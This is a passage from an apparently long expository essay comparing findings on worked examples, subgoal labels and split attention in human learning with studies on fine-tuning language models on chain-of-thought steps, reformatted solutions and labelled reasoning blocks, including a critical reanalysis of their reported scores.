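Most early experiments on language models found that training on worked steps helped. Cobbe and colleagues found a large gap on GSM8K in 2021 using steps written by people. Researchers then began using large models to write the steps, which made training data much cheaper. Magister and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, raised the GSM8K score of T5 XXL, an 11-billion-weight model, from 8.11% to 21.99% by training it on chains of thought from the much larger PaLM 540B. Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step*, trained small models to give the answer and the reasoning as two separate tasks. These models could answer at test time without writing any steps, and they still did better than models trained on answers alone.

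Those scores are very low by current standards, but Yu and colleagues list several later studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which models fine-tuned without steps also performed or generalised much worse.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, made an unusually clean comparison by starting both kinds of training from the same model. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B simple skills, using at most 500 examples of each that showed the steps. The skills included joining letters together, finding the next letter of the alphabet, and multiplying with a letter's ASCII code (the number a computer uses to store it). Then they gave the model up to 500 problems that combined two skills, with answers but no steps.

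The researchers trained one version of the model on the bare answers. For the other, they used rejection sampling fine-tuning, which means they had the model write its own solutions, kept those that reached the correct answer, and trained it on them.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Joining letters and next letter | Joining letters and multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for each skill separately | 60.9% | 72.1% |
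| The same, then bare answers to combined problems | 60.3% | 12.7% |
| The same, then its own steps for combined problems | 82.1% | 89.0% |

More training on correct answers made the model far worse at joining and multiplying. It could already solve most of these problems by writing out the steps, and the new training taught it to skip them. Multiplication is hard to do in one go, while finding the next letter is easy, which probably explains why the other column barely changed.

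The model's own steps worked well because it could already solve some of the combined problems. Llama 2-7B, an older model, scored 0% on both pairings after the same training on separate skills. It had no correct solutions to learn from, and rejection sampling left it at 0%.

### Combining skills on new problems

If training on steps teaches a method, a model should be able to combine pieces it has learned separately. Yao and colleagues tested this with a small transformer, which they trained from scratch so that they could control everything it saw. Their artificial data had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each fact links two entities, as in "Peru's capital is Lima". A two-step question chains two facts. For example, to name the capital of the country where Ana was born, the model first has to find the country.

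The model trained on all the individual facts, but only 95% of them appeared in its two-step training questions. The hardest test used two-step questions built from the other 5%, which the model had learned but had never been trained to combine.

When the training answers gave only the final entity, the model did not learn to answer new questions about the 95% until long after it had memorised its training set. It never learned to answer questions about the 5%, even after millions of updates. When the training answers also named the entity in the middle, the model answered new questions about the 95% almost perfectly within about 4,000 updates and improved greatly on the 5% too.

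Yao and colleagues support this with a bound on the model's generalisation error, the gap between its loss on test questions and its loss in training. For a model trained with steps,

error² ≤ (2R²α / N) × [D(steps) + D(answer given steps)]

N is the number of training examples, α is the share of test questions of an unfamiliar kind, and R reflects how widely the loss can vary. Each D measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, the first for the steps and the second for the answer given the steps. If an unfamiliar question breaks into familiar steps, both distances can be small, and then the error is small too. The bound assumes that training has already succeeded on familiar questions. It can explain why models with steps may do well, but an upper limit on error can't prove that models without steps must do badly, so the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

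The researchers also measured which entity each layer's activity indicated in the trained networks, and tested the effect of changing parts of that activity. Without steps, the eight-layer network had identified the middle entity only by layer 5, which left three layers for looking up the second fact. With steps, it wrote the middle entity down and then had all eight layers for the second fact. Extra passes through the layers seem to matter more than the writing, because the step-trained network could still produce the final entity when the researchers ran it through its layers twice with a blank in place of the middle entity.

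Yao and colleagues' experiment does show transfer to new combinations, but the steps turned each unfamiliar question into two familiar ones. Once the middle entity is written down, the rest of the question is almost identical to a single fact the model has already learned. The model also never had to decide which steps to take, because every question had the same form.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each skill separately, using answers that showed the steps. It then scored only 3.6% on problems that combined finding the next letter with multiplying. Every response copied only the layout the model had learned for multiplication.

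The researchers fixed this by changing the layout without changing the steps. In some training examples, they put a string of random letters before the solution, marked as an earlier step, and trained the model to write its own steps after it. The random letters contained no information about the problem, yet they worked better than more realistic stand-ins. The model's score on the same pairing rose to 96.3%, and 98.9% of its responses used both skills.

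Part of that gain may come from a difference in how the models were tested. The researchers inserted one marker to start the first step and another to start the last, so the new model got a cue to continue that the ordinary one didn't. They also had to know in advance how many skills a problem needed.

The model trained on ordinary answers had learned the skills but didn't combine them. When the researchers instead trained a separate model on each skill, using the same layout, and added together the changes to the weights, the score on the same pairing rose from 3.6% to 70.4%. This resembles the people who had memorised the fortress story but solved the tumour puzzle only after a hint.

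The new layout helped less in other tests. For Llama 2-7B, it raised the same score from 5.0% to 18.7%. On MATH, where the skills overlap too much to separate neatly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2% with only a few examples in its prompt, 44.6% after training on ordinary steps and 46.5% after training on the new layout. On problems that needed five skills, Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from the new layout.

### Giving the answer more weight

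Developers can show a model the steps without training it to write them, by masking the steps in the training loss. In the pens problem, the training answer with steps has about 30 tokens, and only one of them, the final "7", determines whether the answer is right. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so that token gets about 3% of the weight.

*Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) introduces SFTKey, the masking method mentioned earlier, to shift that balance. The model first trains on the steps and the answer together, with markers around each. Masking begins only in a second stage, on the same text.

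In tests on five models and four data sets, average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the gains were uneven. Almost all of the average gain for Qwen3-8B-Base came from OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, where its score rose from 51.8% to 81.2%. Its GSM8K score fell from 83.8% to 83.1%.

The comparison also has a serious gap. The researchers gave the SFTKey models a second round of training but didn't give the ordinary models an equally long one on the full text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

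Shi and colleagues also tried training on the answer section alone, without the first stage. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 71.8%, compared with 67.0% when trained on both the steps and the answer with the same markers. But it never produced the required layout. SmolLM3-3B also improved, and almost never produced the layout on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B-Base got slightly worse. These models had already seen a lot of worked mathematics in pretraining, so they may not have needed to learn how to write steps. Training on the steps may have taught them more about the required layout than about mathematics.

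This is consistent with the poor results from bare answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, the steps were still in the model's context when it learned to predict the answer, so it learned to finish a worked solution. Training on bare answers instead teaches a model to answer without writing out the steps.

### Reading steps and writing them

A student studying the ball problem reads the steps, while a fine-tuned model learns to write them. Sweller and Cooper compared studying a solution with searching for one, and worked examples helped by sparing beginners the search. A model trained on bare answers doesn't search either, because it is given the correct answer every time, so the worked example effect can't explain why steps beat bare answers in fine-tuning. The closest equivalents to a student's practice are reinforcement learning and the rejection sampling that Yin and colleagues used, because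 both require the model to produce its own attempts.

Self-explanation doesn't transfer directly to models either. A student can add a reason that the example leaves out, such as why the second fraction has a denominator of 4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the tokens in the training answer, so an added reason would count as a mistake. If that answer skips a step, the model learns to skip it too.

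The benefits also appear at different times. A worked example helps a student before the test, and during the test the student can work on paper or in their head. A model usually needs to write out the steps for every new problem. Hsieh and colleagues' models were an exception and kept some of the benefit without writing out the steps. Qwen2.5-7B is more typical. Its score fell from 72.1% to 12.7% when it had learned to answer without the working, even though it had still been trained on each separate skill.

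## Headings and labelled steps: rewriting the same solution

A solution can show every step and still leave a learner unsure what the steps are for. Four lines of arithmetic might serve only to find a total, but a student who isn't told this may memorise the arithmetic and miss its purpose. Psychologists call such an intermediate purpose a subgoal. A subgoal label is a short heading, such as "Total pens", above the steps that achieve the subgoal.

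### Subgoal labels for students

The psychologist Richard Catrambone tested these labels in experiments in the 1990s. People learned from worked examples how to use the Poisson distribution, a formula for the chance of seeing a given number of events when you know the average. To get the average, they first needed a total. Suppose five students own one pen each, three own two and two own four. The total is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 19 pens, and dividing by the ten students gives an average of 1.9. Some people studied examples that labelled the result of the multiplying and adding as a total, while others studied the same calculation without the label.

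Catrambone then set problems that required the same total but a different way of finding it. A problem might list each student's pens separately, leaving nothing to multiply, or state the total. People who had studied the labelled examples were more likely to solve these problems.

Learners who have only memorised "multiply each pair and add" will look for pairs to multiply, while those who know that these steps find a total can tell which part of the method to change for a new problem. Catrambone proposes that a label encourages learners to group the steps beneath it and work out why they belong together. This would also explain why even labels with little meaning of their own could help in later experiments.

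Other researchers tried subgoal labels in lessons on App Inventor, a programming tool for beginners, where the label "Create Component" headed steps such as dragging an item out of a palette. The labels improved undergraduates' problem solving in two laboratory experiments, and the effects were similar and perhaps stronger for schoolteachers in an online experiment. But in another experiment, with 138 undergraduates, labels made no difference to how well people solved new problems or to their cognitive load. They did help people outline the procedure, but only when the worked example came before the general instructions.

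To closely replicate Catrambone's test with a language model, researchers would train it on answers with and without labels like "Total pens", then give it problems where the total is calculated differently. *Reformatted Alignment* changed much more than labels.

### One template for every solution

Their method, ReAlign, was meant for chat models in general. They defined 46 kinds of task, from writing emails to correcting code, and wrote a preferred format for most of them by hand. The format for mathematics puzzles consists of a brief analysis, a list of steps, a second list with a detailed explanation, and finally the result and a conclusion.

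GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each solution to fit the format. Its instructions were to change only the format and keep the meaning and information intact. But a terse GSM8K solution has no detailed explanation to put in the second list, so GPT-3.5 had to write one. The average training answer grew from 131 tokens to 328 on GSM8K and from 244 to 375 on MATH.

The researchers generated two rewrites of each solution and kept the longer one, but used the original if a rewrite was less than half its length. For exam questions, a category that excluded mathematics, they also filtered out rewrites that had lost the correct result. GPT-3.5 could leave a chat response unchanged if the format didn't suit the question, but it had to rewrite every mathematics response.

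One sample problem is to count the positive three-digit whole numbers below 500 that have at least two digits the same. Both versions of the solution subtract the 288 numbers with no repeated digit from 400 and get 112. The original does this in running prose, with a stray aside about whether the second digit can be zero. The rewrite puts the three calculations in a numbered list, explains them in a separate list underneath, and then states the result twice more.

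Headings such as "Analysis" and "Conclusion" would fit any problem. They name parts of an answer rather than the purpose of particular steps, so they aren't subgoal labels in Catrambone's sense. The numbered steps are closer to subgoal labels, because each one begins with what it will calculate.

Rewriting the training answers can also change how a model divides up the work. When asked for the total cost of three kinds of book, a model trained on the original answers wrote one long equation, substituted all the prices and simplified. The model trained on rewritten answers calculated the cost of each kind in its own numbered step and then added them. Both got $280, but the second model had less to do in each step.

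### Scores on school and competition problems

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on each training set, with the original and the rewritten solutions, and tested them on both benchmarks.

| Model and training set | GSM8K score, original → rewritten | MATH score, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on GSM8K | 46.77% → 56.63% | 5.02% → 5.46% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on MATH | 14.48% → 25.17% | 6.14% → 7.14% |
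| Mistral-7B, trained on GSM8K | 57.62% → 62.47% | 7.68% → 9.02% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on MATH | 28.35% → 38.21% | 13.18% → 15.30% |

Rewriting helped in all eight comparisons. With about 1,000 test problems, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of roughly 2.2 percentage points, so LLaMA's gain of almost 10 points on GSM8K is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test problems. The gains on MATH are far smaller. One of them, from 5.02% to 5.46%, is 22 more problems solved out of 5,000.

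Training on MATH and testing on GSM8K gives the best evidence of transfer. LLaMA-2-13B gained 10.7 points on school arithmetic without seeing any GSM8K solutions during fine-tuning, so memorising GSM8K's phrases can't explain the gain. But elicitation could, because school arithmetic is easier than competition mathematics and the model may already have been able to do much of it. The numbered steps may have suited easy problems better than the style of the original competition solutions did. In the opposite direction, from easy problems to hard ones, a model would need more than the arithmetic it already had, and rewriting added only 0.4 points for LLaMA and 1.3 for Mistral.

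### What the explanations leave for layout

Because the rewrites added explanation as well as structure, the researchers tried to separate their effects. They had GPT-3.5 write a step-by-step explanation of each original answer, without the full template, and trained the models on those. The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 46.77% | 61.25% |
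| Explanations only | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| Rewritten solutions | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| Gain from explanations | +1.83 points | −7.88 points |
| Left for layout | +8.03 points | +14.79 points |

*Reformatted Alignment* concludes that a well-organised format helps more than step-by-step explanations alone. Subtracting the effect of explanations alone from the total gain seems to support this for LLaMA, leaving about 8 of its 10 points for layout. For Mistral, the same subtraction leaves 14.8 points, more than twice the whole gain from rewriting. Layout could have had that large an effect only if adding explanations did serious harm and the template more than repaired it. A simpler possibility is that the explanations in the control were worse than those in the rewrites.

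The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the two sets of answers differ in more than layout. GPT-3.5 wrote them separately, from different prompts. The control also had a layout of its own, since the sample explanation in its prompt is a numbered list. That sample begins by restating the problem and uses a whole step to explain why half of 48 is 48 divided by 2. The researchers are right that length can't account for the difference on GSM8K, because the explanations averaged 342 tokens and the rewrites 328, but texts of similar length can still contain different information.

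On MATH, LLaMA scored about the same with the explanations (7.30%) as with the template (7.14%), a difference of eight problems out of 5,000. For Mistral, explanations alone raised the score from 13.18% to 13.94%, about a third of the gain from full rewriting. The evidence that layout matters therefore comes mostly from GSM8K.

Mistral's GSM8K scores are uncertain. Rewriting raised the score from 57.62% to 62.47% in the main results, but from 61.25% to 68.16% in the comparison with explanations, and *Reformatted Alignment* gives no reason for the difference. With the lower pair, the amount left for layout falls from 14.8 points to 9.1. If the two pairs come from separate runs of the same training, repeating a run can move the score by 4 to 6 points, which is more than explanations changed LLaMA's score.

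The researchers also varied the template. When they put double angle brackets around each equation, as GSM8K's original solutions do, LLaMA's score rose slightly to 57.01%, but Mistral's fell to 63.61%. Setting the calculations apart from the prose lowered both scores. They take this to mean that formats people find easier to read also work better for models. However, LLaMA's small gain with the brackets doesn't fit that explanation, and the researchers didn't measure how readable people found each variant.

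### The last number in the response

The researchers scored each response by comparing its last number with the correct answer. This rule could have given the rewritten solutions an unfair advantage, because their template ends with the result.

The samples in *Reformatted Alignment* suggest that the advantage could go either way. The original solution to the repeated-digits problem ends on 112, so it would count as correct. The rewrite gives 112 in its last sentence but then repeats the condition "less than 500", so the last number is 500 and the rule would mark a correct solution wrong.

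The rule may have affected the explanation control more. In its prompts, the GSM8K and MATH answers end with a marker followed by the bare result, which suits the rule. But the sample explanation for MATH, about 46 people sitting in rows of seven or eight, correctly concludes that there are "4 rows of 8 people", and the rule would read the answer as 8 instead of 4. The rule would read the GSM8K sample correctly, but only because no other number happens to follow the answer.

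The explanations probably replaced the original answers instead of being added to them, since on MATH the average length rose by only 50 tokens. If so, a model trained on them would have stopped producing the closing marker. Some of Mistral's 7.88-point fall could therefore come from correct answers that the program misread, and measuring the effect of layout by subtraction would wrongly include those points.

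*Reformatted Alignment* reports scores under only this rule, so its results can't settle the question. Rescoring the same responses with a program that looks for the stated answer would settle it. The choice of scoring program can matter a lot. Jiang and colleagues found that a strict program rejected correct GSM8K answers because of bold type alone.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tracked how often it put its final answer in a box, as MATH solutions do. Accuracy and the number of boxed answers rose closely together, and the paper attributes much of the improvement to the model fixing its format. On MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, though, accuracy kept rising after most answers were in boxes, which is harder to explain by formatting. A box is also different from a closing sentence, so we can't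 assume the effect is the same size in ReAlign.

### Headings or uniformity?

Rewriting thousands of solutions with one model and one template also makes them more alike. GSM8K's original solutions vary in phrasing and arrangement because different people wrote them. A model trained on the originals has to learn a mixture of styles, while a model trained on the rewrites gets many examples of one style.

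In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of consistency affects programming. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite human answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, while keeping the meaning. The rewrites changed headings and bullet points, but also tone, sentence structure and punctuation. The researchers then removed rewrites whose content had become much more or less predictable than the original's, which left 944 examples.

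CodeLlama-7B solved 26.56% of test problems on the first attempt after training on the human answers, and 29.82% after training on the rewrites. GPT-4 rated a sample of 100 answers from each set, and both sets averaged 3.70 for correctness. The rewrites averaged slightly higher for helpfulness, at 3.44 compared with 3.29. The two sets match more closely in content than ReAlign's did, although average ratings could miss details that one version adds or drops.

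Li and colleagues attribute the gain to consistency. One measure of how much vocabulary varied between answers fell by two-thirds in the rewritten set. Consistency may also have made up for some mistakes. When a weaker model, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, did the rewriting, the average correctness rating fell to 2.68, yet CodeLlama-7B still scored 26.61%, about the same as with the human answers. This effect had limits. When the weaker model wrote its own answers from scratch, correctness dropped to 1.70 and the score to 26.42%, even though the style stayed uniform.

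If most of ReAlign's gain comes from uniformity, an arbitrary template might have worked nearly as well, as long as every solution followed it. Testing this would require a control that puts unhelpful but equally regular headings over the same sentences, so that the wording stays just as familiar to the model.

### Labelled blocks in stronger models

Newer models write much longer chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, split a million such solutions wherever the text contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hmm". They labelled each piece a "try" and added an "outcome" after it, a short summary of what the piece had established.

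This comes closer than ReAlign to changing layout alone, because the original working stayed in place. But the summaries are new text, written by a separate model, Llama-70B-Instruct, which was told to state the main conclusion of each piece. An average solution had about seven pieces of 689 tokens each, and each summary added 103 tokens, making the reasoning about 15% longer.

The researchers trained two models on the labelled and unlabelled versions. The average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.6% for Llama-Nemotron-8B and from 63.6% to 68.7% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are gains of 2.6 and 5.1 percentage points. The gains of 3.66% and 8.08% that Sarwar and colleagues describe are relative to the starting scores.

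About 90% of the rise in Qwen's average score comes from two small benchmarks. On AIME 2024, it went from 10 correct answers out of 30 to 16, and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, from 30 to 35. Those 11 extra answers have a large effect because the average gives each benchmark equal weight, however few questions it has. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen improved by an average of only 0.7 points.

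A control experiment on Llama-Nemotron-8B tested whether the content of the summaries mattered. The researchers replaced every token in the summaries with the same placeholder symbol, keeping the length and the labels. The table gives the average over all seven benchmarks and over the five other than AIME and AMC23.

| Training answers for Llama-Nemotron-8B | All seven benchmarks | Five larger benchmarks |
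|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| Labelled, with placeholders | 72.2% | 70.8% |
| Labelled, with summaries | 73.6% | 70.9% |

Placeholders contain no information about the problem, yet they produced almost half of the overall gain. On the five larger benchmarks, they did almost as well as real summaries. Nearly all of the summaries' remaining advantage over placeholders comes from three questions, one on AMC23 and two on AIME.

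That gain could have come from the labels, which mark where one attempt ends and the next begins, or from the placeholders, which give the model extra passes through its layers. An experiment with labels and no extra tokens could distinguish these explanations. Yin and colleagues' random letters also had no useful content, yet they made it easier for a model to combine two skills.

The summaries were close to redundant while the model could see its full working, but they became useful once it could not. Sarwar and colleagues gave Llama-Nemotron-8B a second round of training that hid each piece of working once its summary was complete. At test time, they deleted the working as the model went along, which cut the text it had to keep by about 85%. Its average score fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. If the model had learned only to add summaries without using them, its score would probably have fallen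 much further, because the summaries were all it had left to build on.

### Whether the gains last

On GSM8K, the gains are smaller for stronger models. Rewriting added 9.9 points for LLaMA-2-13B and 4.9 or 6.9 for Mistral-7B, depending on which set of results you use. Labelled blocks added 0.9 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B, which started at 90.4%, and lowered Qwen's score by 1.6 points from 92.9%.

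Part of this is a ceiling effect, as a model that already gets 90% right can't gain much. Comparing the percentage change in errors allows for that. LLaMA-2-13B made 19% fewer errors after the rewriting and Llama-Nemotron-8B made 9% fewer after the labelling, while Qwen made 23% more. But on MATH-500, Llama-Nemotron-8B's error rate fell by almost a third, from 9.8% to 6.8%. That is only 15 questions, so it could be partly luck, but it is a reason not to assume that layout stops mattering once a model is good at arithmetic. The two studies also changed different things. ReAlign replaced short human solutions with longer ones, while Sarwar and colleagues added labels to reasoning that was already long and detailed.

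Other research from 2025 gives reasons to suspect that models copy the form of their training answers. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, asked whether small models improve after fine-tuning mainly because they learn the expected format. They concluded that current practice may lead people to overestimate how well these models reason. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, studied distillation and found that models trained on chains of thought that imitated a reasoning model's stylistic patterns performed comparably well. Their argument depends on what counts as style. If a pattern includes going back to check a result, a model that copies it may also be copying a useful reasoning step.

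Structure can also make a model worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring structured output lowered reasoning performance in every open-weight model tested (models whose weights anyone can download). Recent closed models were less affected. The experiments changed the prompt and did not fine-tune the models. Models regained most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned freely first and then put the answer into the required structure, so they still had the ability to solve the problems. Fine-tuning on a layout could similarly raise scores by making the layout so familiar that following it no longer interferes with solving the problem.

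## Keeping related information together: split attention

A label such as "Total pens" sits directly above the steps it describes. If a textbook printed its labels on one page and the steps on another, students would have the same information but would have to match each label to its steps. Split attention is the effort a learner needs to combine pieces of information that appear apart.

Geometry textbooks often split students' attention between a diagram and the text below it. Suppose a diagram shows a triangle ABC with angles of 70° at A and 60° at B, and extends side BC beyond C to a point D. The solution underneath reads "Angle ACB = 180° − 70° − 60° = 50°. Angle ACD = 180° − 50° = 130°." To follow the second sentence, a student has to keep "ACD" in mind, find that angle in the diagram and then return to the text. In an integrated version, each calculation would appear inside the angle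 it gives. Ayres and Sweller, in *The Split-Attention Principle in Multimedia Learning*, recommend presenting such sources at the same time as well as in the same place.

Split attention arises when neither of two sources makes sense alone, which distinguishes it from redundancy. If the diagram already showed every calculation, the text underneath would only repeat it, and a student could ignore the text. Deleting the text would then be better than moving it into the diagram, where it would add clutter.

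### Worked examples that failed in geometry

By the late 1980s, worked examples had been very effective in other parts of mathematics but not in geometry. *Managing One's Own Cognitive Load when Evidence of Split Attention is Present* (Roodenrys, Agostinho and colleagues, 2012) describes how Tarmizi and Sweller investigated this failure in 1988 and concluded that separating the diagram from the solution put extra strain on working memory. Students who studied examples that integrated the two did better than students who studied examples in the usual format.

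Chandler and Sweller extended this research to electrical engineering in 1991. They also tested integrated text and diagrams in ordinary training sessions on a programming language for machine tools, and the group that received them did better.

*Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) combined 58 comparisons covering 2,426 learners and found an average benefit of g = 0.63 for integrated designs. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with integrated materials would do better than about 74% of students with separated ones. But the comparisons averaged only about 42 learners each, and if small studies are more likely to be published when they find a benefit, 0.63 overstates the benefit.

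The benefit also depends on the material. In an earlier meta-analysis by Ginns (2006), it was d = 0.78 for complex material and 0.28 for simple material, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. This fits cognitive load theory, since simple material leaves students more working memory for searching. According to Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024), in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?*, the effect also tends to appear when learners have little expertise or a small working memory, and when the sources overlap little.

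### Doubts about the cause

Roodenrys and colleagues tested whether students could deal with split attention themselves. They gave 86 student teachers ten minutes to study a theory of child development that describes a child's surroundings as nested layers. One group had the text beside the diagram and another had it inside the diagram. A third group also had the text beside the diagram, but were told to circle each description, draw an arrow to the matching layer, number the layers in both places and highlight key words.

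The integrated group did best on recall and on the harder transfer questions, such as one asking which layer the closure of a local homework centre belongs to. The group with instructions did better than the ordinary separated group on both easy and hard transfer questions, but not on recall. Drawing arrows and adding numbers doesn't move the text, so part of the benefit may come from knowing which pieces belong together. Highlighting may also have helped, because it made students pick out the main points.

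After studying, the three groups rated their mental effort similarly. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that integrated materials help by reducing mental load, although students may put the effort they save on searching into understanding. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) reviewed the studies that had measured load, and most of them could not confirm that separated materials impose more of it.

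Some recent experiments have not found a split-attention effect on learning. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found one when students learned about the kidney from a sheet slightly bigger than A3, but not from an A4 sheet. They suspected that crowding on the smaller page had cancelled the benefit of integration. They then gave 146 university students separated or integrated versions on a screen, in a large or a small size. Neither layout nor size made a detectable difference to retention, comprehension or ratings of unnecessary load. A study of that size would nearly always detect the average effect size of 0.63, but would miss one of 0.3 more often than not. The result suggests that integration helped less than average with this material, if it helped at all.

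If searching across the page causes the effect, greater distances should do more harm. Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on this in earlier research. In one of the earlier studies, *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, Pouw and colleagues tested whether separation in space is enough by itself to cause the effect. They varied the distance in simple picture tasks, tasks that paired text with pictures, and more realistic lessons, and found that it made no difference.

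### What separation could cost a language model

A transformer has to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for predicting the next one. The mechanism that does this is also called attention, but it is a calculation and has little in common with a student's attention.

For each token it processes, an attention component in the network gives every available token a score, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the result. If one relevant token scores g higher than each of n irrelevant ones, its weight is

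w = 1 / (1 + n × e⁻ᵍ)

When the gap g is 5, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.60 among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only about 0.13 among 1,000. Training can compensate by widening the gap. When g is 10, the relevant token's weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens is about 0.96.

This formula doesn't include distance, although in practice a token's position can affect its score. In this simplified picture, separating a fact from the step that uses it does harm mainly by putting more competing tokens between them. A few other numbers that could plausibly fit may be harder to rule out than a hundred irrelevant tokens.

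In the pens problem, a model writing "12 − 5" has to choose the 5 rather than the 3 or the 4. A training answer could make this easier by restating the fact just before using it, as in "Ana gives away 5 pens, so 12 − 5 = 7." The order of the premises (the facts given in the problem) could matter for the same reason. If the problem mentions the five pens Ana gives away before it mentions the boxes, the model can still read the whole problem before writing anything, but the facts no longer appear in the order it needs them.

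Sarwar and colleagues added summaries to long solutions, but on the larger benchmarks these did hardly better than meaningless placeholders. Repeating conclusions nearby seems to have added almost nothing while the full working was still available. Those summaries repeated the model's own results, though. A fact buried in a long problem may be harder to pick out, so restating it might help more.

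Markers can also connect related items without moving them. To add 4,736 and 2,815, a model has to work out that the 7 and the 8 are both in the hundreds place. If the numbers in the training answer were written as a4 b7 c3 d6 and a2 b8 c1 d5, the model could match the digits by letter. The students in Roodenrys and colleagues' study similarly numbered the layers in the text and the diagram. Such markers also add tokens, so a fair test would need a control with the same number of uninformative tokens.

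### Separating the prose from the calculations

*Reformatted Alignment* tests separation in training answers more directly. In one variant of the template, GPT-3.5 had to write the calculations separately from the prose, much like the pens answer that lists its calculations at the end. After training on this version of GSM8K, LLaMA-2-13B scored 55.57%, compared with 56.63% for the ordinary template. Mistral-7B scored 62.09%, compared with 68.16%.

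*Reformatted Alignment* takes these losses as evidence that formats natural to people also train models better, but the scores are weak evidence for such a general principle. LLaMA's loss of 1.1 points is about half the standard error for a difference between two scores on this test, so it could easily be chance. Mistral's loss of 6.1 points is nearly three standard errors, which would normally be convincing, but the main results list Mistral's score with the ordinary template as 62.47%, not 68.16%. Against 62.47%, separating the calculations lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

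Even if the loss is real, separation may not have caused it. GPT-3.5 wrote the two sets of solutions from different instructions, so the explanations may differ in quality as well as arrangement. Sentences without numbers also give a model less information. For example, "Multiply the boxes by the pens in each" doesn't state that there are 3 boxes with 4 pens in each.

The separated version may not be less natural, either. Mathematics textbooks routinely put equations on their own lines. A preference for human habits also can't easily explain why LLaMA scored 8.8 points lower after training on GSM8K's original solutions, which people wrote, than after training on the version with separate calculations.

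The separated version of an easy problem may not create split attention in the strict sense. Anyone who has read the pens problem can follow "3 × 4 = 12; 12 − 5 = 7" without the prose, so the prose is closer to redundant. A harder problem, in which the calculations make no sense without the explanation, would be a better test.

### Facts that never appear together

Related information can also be separated because it comes from different documents. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but probably doesn't describe the city's climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model trained on these pages may do better if it writes "the capital of France is Paris" before it answers.

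"Why think step by step? Reasoning emerges from the locality of experience" proposes that written steps help because people learn mostly about things near each other in time and space, and a document usually covers a few closely related topics. A model learns some direct connections from each document and links them by reasoning.

The simplest case has three variables. Suppose A is heavy rain, B is a flooded road and C is a late bus. Weather reports mention A with B, and traffic reports mention B with C, but no report mentions A with C. If rain delays the bus only by flooding the road, then

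P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum covers both possibilities for B, flooded and not flooded.

Suppose a road floods on 90% of days with heavy rain and 10% of other days, and the bus is late on 80% of days with a flood and 10% of days without. After heavy rain, the chance of a late bus is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If it rains heavily on half of all days, the bus is late on 45% of days overall. A model that has never seen heavy rain and late buses together may answer 0.45 when asked how likely the bus is to be late after heavy rain. If it first works out the chance of a flood, it can reach 0.73 without learning any new facts.

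Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for longer chains. They assume that the model sees only neighbouring pairs of variables and that its loss includes a term pulling it towards giving every value the same probability. Asked directly about two distant variables, such a model gives each of the k possible values a probability of 1/k. If it goes through the steps, its average estimate is

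λp + (1 − λ)/k,

where p is the true probability and λ is between 0 and 1. The squared bias is then (1 − λ)² times as large as for the direct answer. If each of two links keeps 90% of the true relationship, λ is 0.81 and the squared bias falls by about 96%.

The theorem's result depends largely on its assumptions, because nothing in this training pushes the model toward the right answer for a distant pair. In experiments, real transformers tended to predict the overall frequency instead, like the 45% for late buses, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

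For those experiments, Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 artificial networks of cause and effect, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. They kept the ten networks with the strongest relationships between the pairs of variables they planned to test. For each of these ten, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of some variables from one neighbourhood of the network, and the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together.

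The researchers then asked the models for the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other. The models' estimates were closer to the true probability when they first wrote down values for variables in between, and they did about as well choosing these variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing values for irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate steps were unnecessary for pairs that had appeared together in training, because direct answers were already almost perfect.

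Two controls support the locality explanation. Steps gave little advantage when samples contained nearly all the variables. When samples grouped variables according to the wrong network, the models didn't learn reliable connections to join up, and the variables they wrote down fully connected the two ends only 34% of the time, compared with 70% after local training.

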